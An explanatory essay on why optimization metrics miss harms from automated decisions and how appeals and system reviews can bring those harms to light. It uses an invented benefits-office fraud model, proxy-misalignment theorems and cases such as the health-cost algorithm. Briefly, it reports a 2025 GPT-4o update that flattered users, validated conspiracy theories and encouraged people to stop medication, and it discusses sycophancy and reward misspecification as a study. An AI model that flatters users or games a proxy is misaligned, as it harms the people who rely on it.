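# Appeals and Reviews That Bring Harms Missed by Optimization Metrics to Light

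## What are appeal and review paths, and what is a harm that a metric misses?

Benefits agencies, hospitals, schools, employers and online platforms use automated systems to make decisions about people, such as whom to investigate for fraud or admit to a care programme. The organisations behind these systems usually build or adjust them to improve some number. Appeal and review paths are procedures that let people ask for a second look at what a system did to them, and let somebody reconsider the system itself. They are needed partly because a system can harm people without anyone inside the organisation noticing, even while the number improves.

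An *optimization metric* is the number that an organisation trains, tunes or manages a system to improve. It is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers or the public care about. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) list some well-known cases in which the proxy diverged from what it was meant to measure: health costs used to measure health needs, or a school's past results used to grade its present students.

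The checks meant to catch harm also rely on proxies. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues use the environmental impact assessment as their model. Assessors estimate how much pollutant a project would add to a river, but don't measure the illness or spoiled crops that follow, which are the reason for caring about the river. A *missed harm*, then, is a harm that appears in neither the optimization metric nor the evaluations used to approve the system.

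The *affected person* is anyone who bears the consequences of a system's outputs, whether or not they use the system. *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an equally broad definition, under which affected people "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system".

### The benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office pays an income-tested benefit and wants to reduce fraud. Fraud is hard to observe, so the office tunes a fraud model to maximize money recovered per year. The model scores each claimant from payroll data and declared earnings. If the score is above a threshold, the office suspends the payment and sends a demand, always for €500 to keep the example simple. In the old case files, earnings that jumped from month to month often accompanied concealed work, so the model weights such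 jumps heavily.

Carers' earnings can be irregular. For example, someone who looks after a disabled parent might take paid shifts when a sister can take over, earn €900 in March and nothing in April, and declare all of it.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Carers the model flags wrongly | 100 | 1,000 |
| Carers among them who appeal | 0 | 100 |
| Carers who win their appeal | 0 | 80 |
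| Money collected that claimants did owe | €1.95m | €2.54m |
| Money collected from carers who owed nothing | €0.05m | €0.46m |
| Money recovered (the optimization metric) | €2.00m | €3.00m |

Managers look at the bottom row, which has gone up by half. If *F* is money claimants owed and *W* is money they did not, the metric is *R* = *F* + *W*, and a rise in *W* looks the same as a rise in *F*. Here €410,000 of the €1 million improvement came from carers who had done nothing wrong. The table shows the split only because the example is invented. A real office would have to investigate the cases to find it.

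The approval test did not reveal the harm either, because when the office checked the model against past cases, it counted a case as confirmed fraud whenever the claimant paid the demand. A carer who paid out of fear would therefore count as a correct detection. *W* also understates the damage, since it leaves out the missed rent and the weeks spent hunting for payslips. The disabled parent never applied for anything, but is also an affected person if the suspended payment was covering part of the care.

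The office sees only 100 appeals and €40,000 in cancelled demands, a little over 1% of the money recovered. It could easily treat these as ordinary error.

### Appeals, reports and two kinds of review

An *appeal* is a request by an affected person to reconsider a particular decision. A *report* is an account of a bad experience with a system. It need not ask anyone to change a decision, and often there is no decision to change. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example of such reports, which followed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users had no decision to appeal, but they complained online that the model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Their complaints led OpenAI to roll the update back about a week later.

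People may ask for a *case review*, which reconsiders one decision, or a *system review*, which reconsiders the target, the rules or the continued use of the whole system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes contestation as explicit demands on identifiable actors, from an explanation or compensation to policy change and structural reform. It distinguishes contestation from resistance, in which people evade or work around a system. A carer who starts spreading her shifts evenly to keep her score down is resisting in this sense, and the office learns nothing from it.

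### Contestability and recourse

Her evasion also resembles what computer scientists call *recourse*, which is what a person can change about themselves to get a different result from a decision that is taken as correct. *Contestability* means that the people affected by a decision can challenge it as wrong and have it reconsidered. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain the difference with a loan. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that she would have defaulted and asks what to change so that she gets the loan and repays it. An applicant contesting the refusal maintains that she would have repaid the loan without changing anything.

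Their definitions also apply to the benefits office. Let *y* = 1 if a claimant concealed income and *y* = 0 if not. Given the office's purpose, the right decision is to flag exactly the people with *y* = 1, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *normatively correct*. The office cannot observe *y*, only records *x*, so the best it could do is flag a claimant when the true probability of concealment given those records, *p*(*x*), exceeds a threshold *τ*. A decision that follows this rule is *epistemically correct*. The actual decision can differ even from this one, because the office uses an estimate of *p* and its data may contain mistakes.

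Suppose that *τ* is 0.3 and that 40% of claimants with earnings like our carer's really are hiding income. Flagging her is then epistemically correct, because it follows from a risk that the office chose to run. It is also normatively wrong, because she hid nothing, and her payslips may win her the appeal. But she cannot use them to challenge the threshold itself. Freiesleben and colleagues leave that kind of challenge aside, though they grant that someone could object that a threshold allows too high a risk of false accusation, which is an argument for a system review.

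Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which is about changing a future decision, from contestability, which is about changing a past one. They add that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects from the start that it was an error, which the institution may prefer not to find. They separate both from the *justification* of using a model on a whole population, where the burden of proof falls on different people. The person contesting a decision has to detect the error in her own case, while the model's developers and the authority using it have to show that the model is reliable.

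For the carer, recourse would be advice to find steadier work. Even if she could follow it, her file would then show a flag and a change of behaviour, but no record of a mistake.

### From a harm to a change in the system

Before harm to carers can lead to a change in the model, a carer has to learn of the decision, file an appeal, get a hearing and receive a remedy. The office then has to record her case and combine it with others, and someone with authority has to decide what to do about the system. If any step fails, the earlier steps don't lead to a change in the model, though what is lost depends on which step fails.

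*Learning of the decision.* The standard account of this stage, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), splits the early life of a dispute into naming (seeing that one has been injured), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). In their example, asbestosis became the basis of compensation claims only when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. A carer who assumes a smaller payment is a routine adjustment has not yet reached naming. With automated systems, someone must also recognise the harm as a failure of the AI, a step that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists separately. Without that recognition nobody complains, and managers can easily mistake the lack of complaints for satisfaction.

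*Filing.* The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) list the usual obstacles: not knowing that the procedure exists, language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal. In the benefits office, 900 of the 1,000 carers stop at or before this point, so they lose money and the office doesn't get their evidence. Felstiner and colleagues thought that most attrition happens this early. They concluded that reforms that ease access to the courts may mainly help people who have already managed to turn an injury into a dispute.

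An appeal needs a hearing, in which somebody looks at what the carer brings. Running the same records through the same model again will give the same score, so without a real hearing the office never gets the facts that its data lacked, in this case that she had declared every shift. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the evidence needed to trigger a review, and for the latter they ask only for a serious possibility of error. An office that demands full proof before it opens the file has in effect removed the hearing.

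An appeal path needs a remedy. If the carer spends weeks on an appeal and the office agrees with her but keeps the €500, other carers who hear about it have little reason to try.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) starts from the problem that a person who has been harmed cannot know whether her experience is isolated or part of a pattern. The caseworkers may not know either. If they close 80 files with the note "payslips accepted" and never record that each appellant was a carer, the pattern is lost, even though every appeal succeeded. *Aggregated reporting* means collecting individual reports about one system over time to test for patterns, using statistics when there are enough reports, and act on them.

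Dai and colleagues compare two American reporting schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set up its scheme to settle complaints one at a time, passing each to the bank concerned, which must respond. As far as Dai and colleagues know, insights from the complaint database have not led to further enforcement or legislation, although academics have since found troubling trends in it. Officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for side effects that turn up abnormally often across all reports, and have found several that way.

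An appeal or review path needs a decision by someone with authority. Metcalf and colleagues argue that impact assessments produce accountability only if their methods go before a forum that can order changes to the system or provide a remedy for harm. The same applies to appeals. An appeals officer who can refund €500 but cannot change the model may fully understand the problem and still be unable to fix it. NIST asks organisations to build reports and appeals from affected communities into the metrics they use to evaluate the system. Where this connection is missing, people take their complaints outside the organisation. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) found that the discovery of harm in AI was ad hoc and limited to what people had managed to escalate on social media or in the press.

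### Why correcting one case leaves the optimization untouched

A successful appeal changes one output. The carer's flag goes from 1 to 0 and she gets her money back. The estimate of *p*, the threshold *τ* and the instruction to maximize *R* do not change, so the next carer with the same earnings gets the same score, and the first carer may get it again next year.

The losses also give the office no reason to fix the problem. The 80 successful appeals cost it €40,000, while the other 920 carers contributed €460,000, so flagging carers is still worthwhile by the metric alone. Retraining on the outcomes would not help much, because the office treats payment as confirmation of fraud and would record those 920 carers as fraudsters and only 80 as mistakes.

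*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues for giving individuals stronger rights to evidence, accepts this limit and says that such rights complement structural interventions but cannot replace them. Combining cases does not necessarily overcome the limit. Class actions are often just individual disputes bundled for convenience, with no aim of shifting control over how the organisation works, as Felstiner and colleagues remark in a note to *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. A settlement could provide a thousand refunds and leave the model running. The main exception is a court ruling on the rule itself, which binds the office in later cases, so a single appeal can achieve what a system review would.

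### The five possible decisions about a system

NIST expects organisations to determine whether a system achieves its purposes and whether its deployment should proceed, and to assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The options it mentions include recalibration, mitigation and removal. The choices fall into five categories, based on what happens to the optimization.

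| Decision | In the benefits office | The optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keep the model and refund those who win appeals | Stays as it is |
| Change the target | Tune for debts that an investigation has confirmed | Pursues a different number |
| Add a constraint | Send no demand over irregular earnings until a caseworker has checked the payslips | Pursues the same number with fewer ways to raise it |
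| Pause | Stop new suspensions and demands while someone examines the flagged cases | Stops for a time |
| Withdraw | Switch the model off and check claims by other means | Ends |

Continuing to run the model can be defensible if someone has looked at the pattern and judged the harm small or repairable. That justification is missing when the model keeps running because the question never reached anyone. Changing the target to confirmed debts is the most fundamental change that keeps the model, but confirming each debt requires an investigation, and confirmed debts are also a proxy. Adding a constraint takes less work but protects only the people its wording covers. If the office writes it for "carers" because carers were the ones who appealed, seasonal workers with the same irregular earnings remain exposed. A pause prevents new harm but leaves open what happens when the model restarts.

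None of the five gives the 920 carers their money back. To repay them, the office would have to reopen cases it regards as closed, including 900 that nobody ever appealed.

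## Why do metrics miss harms, and why can further optimization deepen them?

The usual answer is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks. The law describes a pattern, but it takes a model to determine what suffers when the measure fails and at what point more optimization starts to do damage.

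### A model of an incomplete target

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a designer who gives a system an objective and lets it change the world. The state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* attributes that the designer cares about, and her utility *U*(*s*) rises with each of them. A resource constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits the attributes jointly. *C* also rises with each attribute, so once *C*(*s*) reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *b*ᵢ.

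The designer cannot specify everything she cares about, so she gives the system a proxy *V* that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes she cares about. The system then changes the state, by any route, until *V* is as high as the constraint allows.

The example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*a*), quality of engagement (*q*), diversity of content (*d*) and community well-being (*w*). Utility is the sum of the four, and the constraint *a*² + *q*² + *d*² + *w*² ≤ 100 represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on the metric *V* = *a* + *q*. The platform starts with something like a chronological feed, high in diversity and well-being. The table shows one path from there, with no attribute allowed to fall below zero.

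| State (*a*, *q*, *d*, *w*) | Proxy *V* | Utility *U* |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78) | 4 | 17.6 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2) | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, because the platform had little revenue and could spare some diversity. After the second row, it does harm at an accelerating rate. Raising *a* from 6.78 to 7.07 uses as much of the budget as cutting *d* from 2 to 0 frees, so gaining the last half-point or so of the proxy lowers utility by 3.4 points. A manager who watches only *V* sees it rise throughout, with no sign that utility starts to fall at 10.

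### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 shows that if the proxy *V* is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and the optimization settles at a final state, then every omitted attribute *k* ends at its floor, *s*ₖ = *b*ₖ. An omitted attribute such as diversity can therefore fall to its floor even if nobody wants less of it. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an included attribute. That would raise *V*, so the state could not have been the optimum.

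That need not be a disaster, since life at the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it is one. For a utility level *u*, take all the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least *u* (floors aside):

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

The condition is that this set is compact for every *u*. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if the following is true. For any *u*, any incomplete proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that full optimization brings utility down to *u* or lower whenever the floor *b*ₖ is below *B*. So if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, full optimization can leave the designer arbitrarily badly off. Fairly ordinary diminishing returns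 are enough to satisfy the condition.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) examines when maximizing a proxy does harm and finds Theorem 2 both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only where floors are low. If the platform starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), a wasteful state that uses 36 of the 100 units and yields a utility of 12, fully optimizing the same proxy raises utility to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being fall to zero. The theorem is too strong because compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can obviously fail in a world with such a limit.

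Neth therefore proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When this holds, Theorem 1 implies that full optimization ends in a worse state than it started from. The chronological feed narrowly meets the condition, because with diversity at zero the platform's utility can reach at most √300, about 17.3, compared with 17.6 at the start. The wasteful state does not meet it. In practice, the danger depends on how much good an institution already does that its target omits.

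All of these results describe where optimization ends and give no speed. An organisation that tunes its system lightly may never reach the downturn.

### Naming everything is not enough

Optimizing a metric can still cause harm after the missing attributes are added, if the metric weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. If the feasible states are bounded, optimizing such a proxy can push utility down to a level *η* exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is worth *η* or less. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the paper's example, a system runs a restaurant kitchen and optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it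 gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

In the platform example, giving the missing attributes a token weight helps little. Suppose the designers add diversity and well-being to the proxy but weight revenue and engagement ten times as heavily. The optimum moves to about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where utility is 15.5, still lower than that of the feed they started with.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a small error in the proxy reward keeps a system from its goal. The proxy is correct except that it also rewards an intermediate step, at one-twentieth of the reward for the goal itself. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a very long time elsewhere before it can return, so a system that maximizes average reward stays at the intermediate step.

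Other recent work treats the gap between goal and metric statistically. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as *G* = *M* + *ξ*, where *M* is the metric and *ξ* the discrepancy, and models optimization as keeping only cases where *M* exceeds a rising threshold *m*. In the strong form of the law, the expected goal, E[*G* | *M* > *m*], falls as the threshold rises. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of hard optimization depends on how common extreme discrepancies are compared with extreme values of the goal. As extreme discrepancies become more common, hard optimization goes from useless to harmful, because a very high score is increasingly likely to result from a very large error.

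None of this shows how likely these harms are in a real system. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and their model leaves open how often training or management would produce one.

### Updating the proxy, and what an appeal could add

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the designer intervene. At regular intervals she looks at the state and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. This alone guarantees her nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, and her only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only where that frees resources for an included one. They also assume that *U* is concave, *C* is convex and both are smooth.

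The designer then needs to know each attribute's *sensitivity*, (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), which is the utility she gains per unit of resources spent on it. Theorem 3 states that if the proxy includes the *J* most sensitive attributes, every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises utility, provided the system stays close enough to its current state. She can repeat this process with guaranteed improvement until the top *J* + 1 attributes are equally sensitive, as long as the system does not move too far between checks.

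On the platform, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement as their proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should stop optimizing. Their only mistake is to keep using the same proxy past that point. If they reach (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2), the sensitivities are reversed, and the proxy should then consist of diversity and well-being.

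Neth objects that a designer who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity in every state would hardly need a proxy. He suggests the more modest approach of optimizing until things get worse, then building a better proxy and starting again. The designer then needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling, although delayed effects and outside causes can make even that hard to tell. The approach also doesn't ensure improvement, since utility may fall from the first step.

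An appeal could help with either procedure. It can identify an attribute that the designer left out and provide evidence that somebody has lost it, as when a carer shows the benefits office a missed rent payment, but it cannot supply the sensitivity. Diversity on the platform falls from the first step, while utility is rising from 17.6 to 20. Users who miss the old variety would complain throughout this rise and would be right about their loss, but the designers would still have to judge whether the gain in utility was worth it.

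Appeals also have to arrive in time, because the guarantee assumes that the system does not change the world too quickly for people to react. If an appeal takes a year and engineers retune the model every month, the evidence is about a version of the system that they replaced long ago.

### One designer and many people

The model has one principal, who knows her own utility, whereas a real system affects many people, who disagree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the aggregation of many people's preferences to future work.

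Whether optimization has gone too far depends on whose goals are counted. Suppose one group of people cares only about the platform's revenue and engagement, and another only about diversity and well-being. Along the path in the table, the first group's total goes from 4 to 10 to 14.1, and the second's from 13.6 to 10 to 0. The final state is the best one possible for the first group. The conclusion that optimization should have stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) came from weighting the four attributes equally, which the first group has no reason to accept. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes this as a form of misalignment in its own right, in which a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly yet still serve one group at the expense of others.

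Theorem 1 holds even when people disagree about the utility function *U*, because its proof uses only the proxy and the constraint. If a proxy leaves out something that some people need, full optimization reduces that thing to its minimum, however anyone adds up the gains and losses. Theorem 3 does require agreement on *U*, because attributes cannot be ranked by sensitivity without it.

Neth allows the attributes to represent different people's well-being, provided there is already a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. He also offers a looser interpretation, in which the omitted attributes are parties who had no representative when the others bargained over how to divide the resources. This interpretation seems to fit appeals better. An appeal can bring a missing party into the negotiation, but the parties must still negotiate how much she should receive.

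### Averages that hide small groups

To update a proxy, the designer must also see what has declined. Organisations often can't, partly because they look at averages.

An overall score weights each group by its size. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 9,800 patients and 50% of another 200, so its overall accuracy is 94.1%. If engineers retrain it and accuracy rises to 96% for the large group but drops to 20% for the small one, overall accuracy still rises to 94.5%.

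*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, describes the best-known real case. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to identify patients who needed extra care, and it predicted health costs as a proxy for illness. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5. Yet cost had looked like an effective proxy by some measures of predictive accuracy. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*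 points out that the finding rests on a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

Obermeyer and colleagues could split the results by race because they had race in their data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a model that detects enlarged hearts in medical images. It compares groups defined by existing records, such as race, with groups that an algorithm finds by searching for uneven performance. Across the groups the algorithm found, the model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Among the groups defined by records, the largest gap was for Black patients, at 0.13 above the average. An audit by race alone would have missed a group in which the model overlooked nine in ten cases. However, a search for extremes will find some by chance, and the difference in sensitivity was statistically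 significant for 6 of 17 groups.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tests the same problem by planting two distortions in medical images and telling the auditor about only one. Checking for the known distortion revealed some performance gaps but missed the much larger ones caused by the other. Searching without any labels found these larger gaps. Patients who appeal may do something similar, since they can describe a feature of their case that has no field in the records.

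### Outcomes nobody observes for refused people

Some harms are missing from the data because the decision itself prevented anyone from recording them. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) gives examples: a detained defendant cannot be arrested while on bail, a refused borrower has no loan to repay, and a rejected job candidate has no performance record. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also occurs in medical testing, child welfare and content moderation, according to the literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

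A lender whose managers want a high repayment rate might lend to 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 570 repay, a rate of 95%. With a stricter cut-off, it would lend to only 400 of those 600, and 392 would repay, a rate of 98%. The stricter rule raises the repayment rate but turns away 178 more people who would have repaid. Since they never get a loan, the lender's records don't show that rejecting them was a mistake.

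Statisticians can partly make up for missing outcomes. Lenders use "reject inference", which estimates rejected applicants' outcomes by extrapolating from accepted applicants, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. Another approach uses disagreement between judges. If one judge releases the kind of defendant whom another detains, the first judge's cases provide some evidence about the second's. This fails where all the judges agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom every expert would refuse never appear in the labelled data, so nobody can check how accurate the experts or the model are on them.

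Records also miss people who never use the service that keeps them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts homelessness, as measured by the use of homelessness services. This measure does not count people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. Most homeless people in the county do use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, so a twelve-month window includes many of them. The same measure would work less well in a warmer place.

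An appeal is one of the few ways a refused applicant can add to the record. She can show a lender that she repaid a loan elsewhere, and if the lender then approves her application, it will find out whether she repays this one.

### Short-term signals for long-term welfare

Organisations also miss harms that appear only after their tests end. Online platforms typically run experiments for three days to three months, but they care about effects over the following quarter or year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities knew about how short-term and long-term effects differ.

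Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking shown to a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. A team that judged either change by these early results would have made the wrong decision.

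Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most participants did not consider them a prevalent concern and thought the published literature overstates them because they make better stories. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision researchers would have made after two weeks matched the one after two months. But the exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including changes to signals of content quality, where one would expect harm to users to show up.

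Longer experiments would still miss some harms, because the long-run outcome typically discussed, the number of people who use the platform each day six months later, is also a proxy. People can use a service every day even though it is bad for them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a formal model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender exploits the gap between what tempts users and what serves their interests by steering them towards options that engage them without satisfying them. Neth sees the same failure in language models trained on human approval, which become sycophantic because users like it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits that description. Daily use may keep rising in such cases, so the first evidence of harm may well be a complaint.

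## Why can a technically correct optimization still be illegitimate?

Even if the benefits office fixed its model so that it flagged exactly the claimants who had concealed income, claimants could still object on three grounds unrelated to accuracy.

A technically correct optimization can still be illegitimate for three reasons. The first is that whoever chose the target had no right to choose it. If parliament created a benefit to keep people out of poverty, and a software supplier decided that the system should maximize money recovered, the supplier changed the purpose of the benefit without a mandate. The second is that nobody can give the claimant reasons that she could accept or dispute. The third is that she cannot challenge the result. Even if the decision about her is right this year, she depends on the benefits office continuing to get it right and can do nothing if it doesn't.

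Legitimacy is the standing to impose decisions on people. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in asking who exercises power, how, and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is exercised, but they don't explain why this decision-maker has it. If your friend is bad with money and you are an excellent investor who cares about him, you would probably manage his finances better than he does, but that does not entitle you to manage them.

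Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a lender or insurer needs no new authorisation to automate its use of powers that the law has already legitimated. They are concerned with the new power that arises when automation brings in another party or changes what an existing one can do. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, its developer Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state.

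### Who chose the target?

An optimization has an objective, constraints and decision variables, which are the things the decision-maker can change. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) shows that all three involve value judgements.

A shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. An outsider cannot tell from the model alone whether the designer overlooked those conditions or deliberately ignored them, because the objective looks the same either way. Decision variables also involve assumptions about control. For example, a model might treat a regulatory fine as a single number to set, which leaves out the question of who should set it and through what process.

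The choice between objective and constraint also matters. Laufer and colleagues describe a city that can provide transport in two ways:

- maximize profit, subject to access ≥ *A*
- maximize access, subject to cost ≤ *B*

Both versions include access and money, and a private operator following the first and a public agency following the second can each truthfully call their plan optimal. But the operator has no reason to provide more access than *A*, because solutions tend to sit at the edge of a constraint, while the agency provides as much access as the budget *B* allows.

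Any decision is optimal for some choice of objective and permitted options. For example, replacing "maximize" with "minimize" makes the worst plan the optimal one. Calling a decision optimal therefore does not justify it until someone has defended the objective.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) make a similar point about the health-care algorithm that predicted costs. The health system may simply have wanted to reduce its costs, although people usually describe the case as one of a bad proxy that engineers could fix by predicting illness instead. If reducing costs was the goal, the algorithm's target matched it very well, and the patients' objection is to the goal itself. An appeals officer who can only correct errors cannot address that objection.

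### Reasons that people could accept or dispute

Barocas and colleagues think the common defence of opaque models, that human minds are opaque too, makes the wrong comparison, because lenders, employers and universities rarely leave important decisions to one person's private judgement. These institutions use rules and procedures, partly because individuals are inconsistent and hard to understand. The procedures often require reasons and allow challenges, protections that automation can remove.

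Barocas and colleagues borrow a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two kinds of arbitrary decision. The first kind is inconsistent. The result depends on the day or the official, so similar people are treated differently and find it hard to plan their lives. Software helps here because it applies the same rule every time. The second kind follows a rule that has no good reason behind it, and applying the rule consistently doesn't fix that. Their example is a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes.

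Learning a rule from data may not solve this second problem, even though a criterion then counts only to the extent that it predicts the target. Suppose, in the shoe example, that the only supplier makes sizes below 8 in red and larger sizes in blue, and that runners with bigger feet are faster. Choosing runners with blue shoes then reliably produces a faster team. But the coach still can't give a sensible reason for rejecting a fast runner with small feet, and the rule will stop working when a second supplier opens.

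Even a criterion with an obvious connection to the outcome can be unacceptable. Many US states limit car insurers' use of "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse. A death in the family can cause financial hardship and so make a claim more likely, but the driver is not responsible for it.

Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as *public reasons*, meaning reasons that people broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. The idea comes from John Rawls, who applied it mainly to the essentials of a constitution. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle much more detailed questions, such as how many people a court may wrongly detain to prevent one crime. Reasonable people disagree about the facts and how to weigh them. Public reason can rule out shoe colour as a basis for allocation, but it will often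 leave several defensible targets.

### *Against Predictive Optimization*

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attack on learned decision rules, mostly avoids these philosophical questions and focuses on whether the systems do what their developers promise. It defines *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict future outcomes and making decisions about individuals based on those predictions. A college does this if it uses a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't meet the definition, nor does training a model to imitate admissions officers. The fraud model in the benefits office falls just outside the definition because it estimates what claimants have already done.

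Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including news stories, machine-learning papers and descriptions of data-science competitions. They found 47 potential examples and selected eight that were consequential, widespread, still in use and well enough documented to study. These included COMPAS, a child-maltreatment screening tool in Allegheny County, HireVue's hiring assessments, Upstart's loan model and the health-cost algorithm. Developers typically claimed that such systems were accurate, fair and efficient. The team raises seven criticisms of these claims.

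| Criticism | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so help with her studies would do little |
| The target differs from the goal | Courts want to know about future crime, but the data record arrests |
| The training data differ from the people the system is used on | Some places using a pretrial tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in its training data |
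| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment |
| Technical fixes cannot remove differences between groups | If groups have different underlying rates, a calibrated score cannot give them equal false positive rates |
| People cannot adequately contest decisions | Defendants cannot change or challenge the information that COMPAS uses about them |
| People adapt to the metric | Borrowers take out store cards to raise their credit scores |

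Wang and three colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that engineers cannot easily fix these problems, because they arise from the way developers build such systems. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a larger group that includes all four, return to the gap between predicting well and improving people's lives.

The contestability criticism concerns the third complaint, that people cannot challenge the result. Wang and colleagues say that a person needs an explanation she can understand, access to her data and details of the model, and an accessible way to get errors reviewed and corrected. None of the eight systems seemed to offer enough of this. Wang and colleagues suggest that cost may be the reason, since developers sell these systems partly on the promise of removing people from the process. Upstart, for example, advertises that over 75% of its loan decisions are fully automated.

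Some automated systems may save money only because most people who could appeal don't. If automation saves *s* per decision, a proper review costs *c*, and a share *q* of all decisions go to review, the net saving per decision is *s* − *qc*. With a saving of €20 and a review cost of €300, the net saving disappears once one in 15 decisions goes to review.

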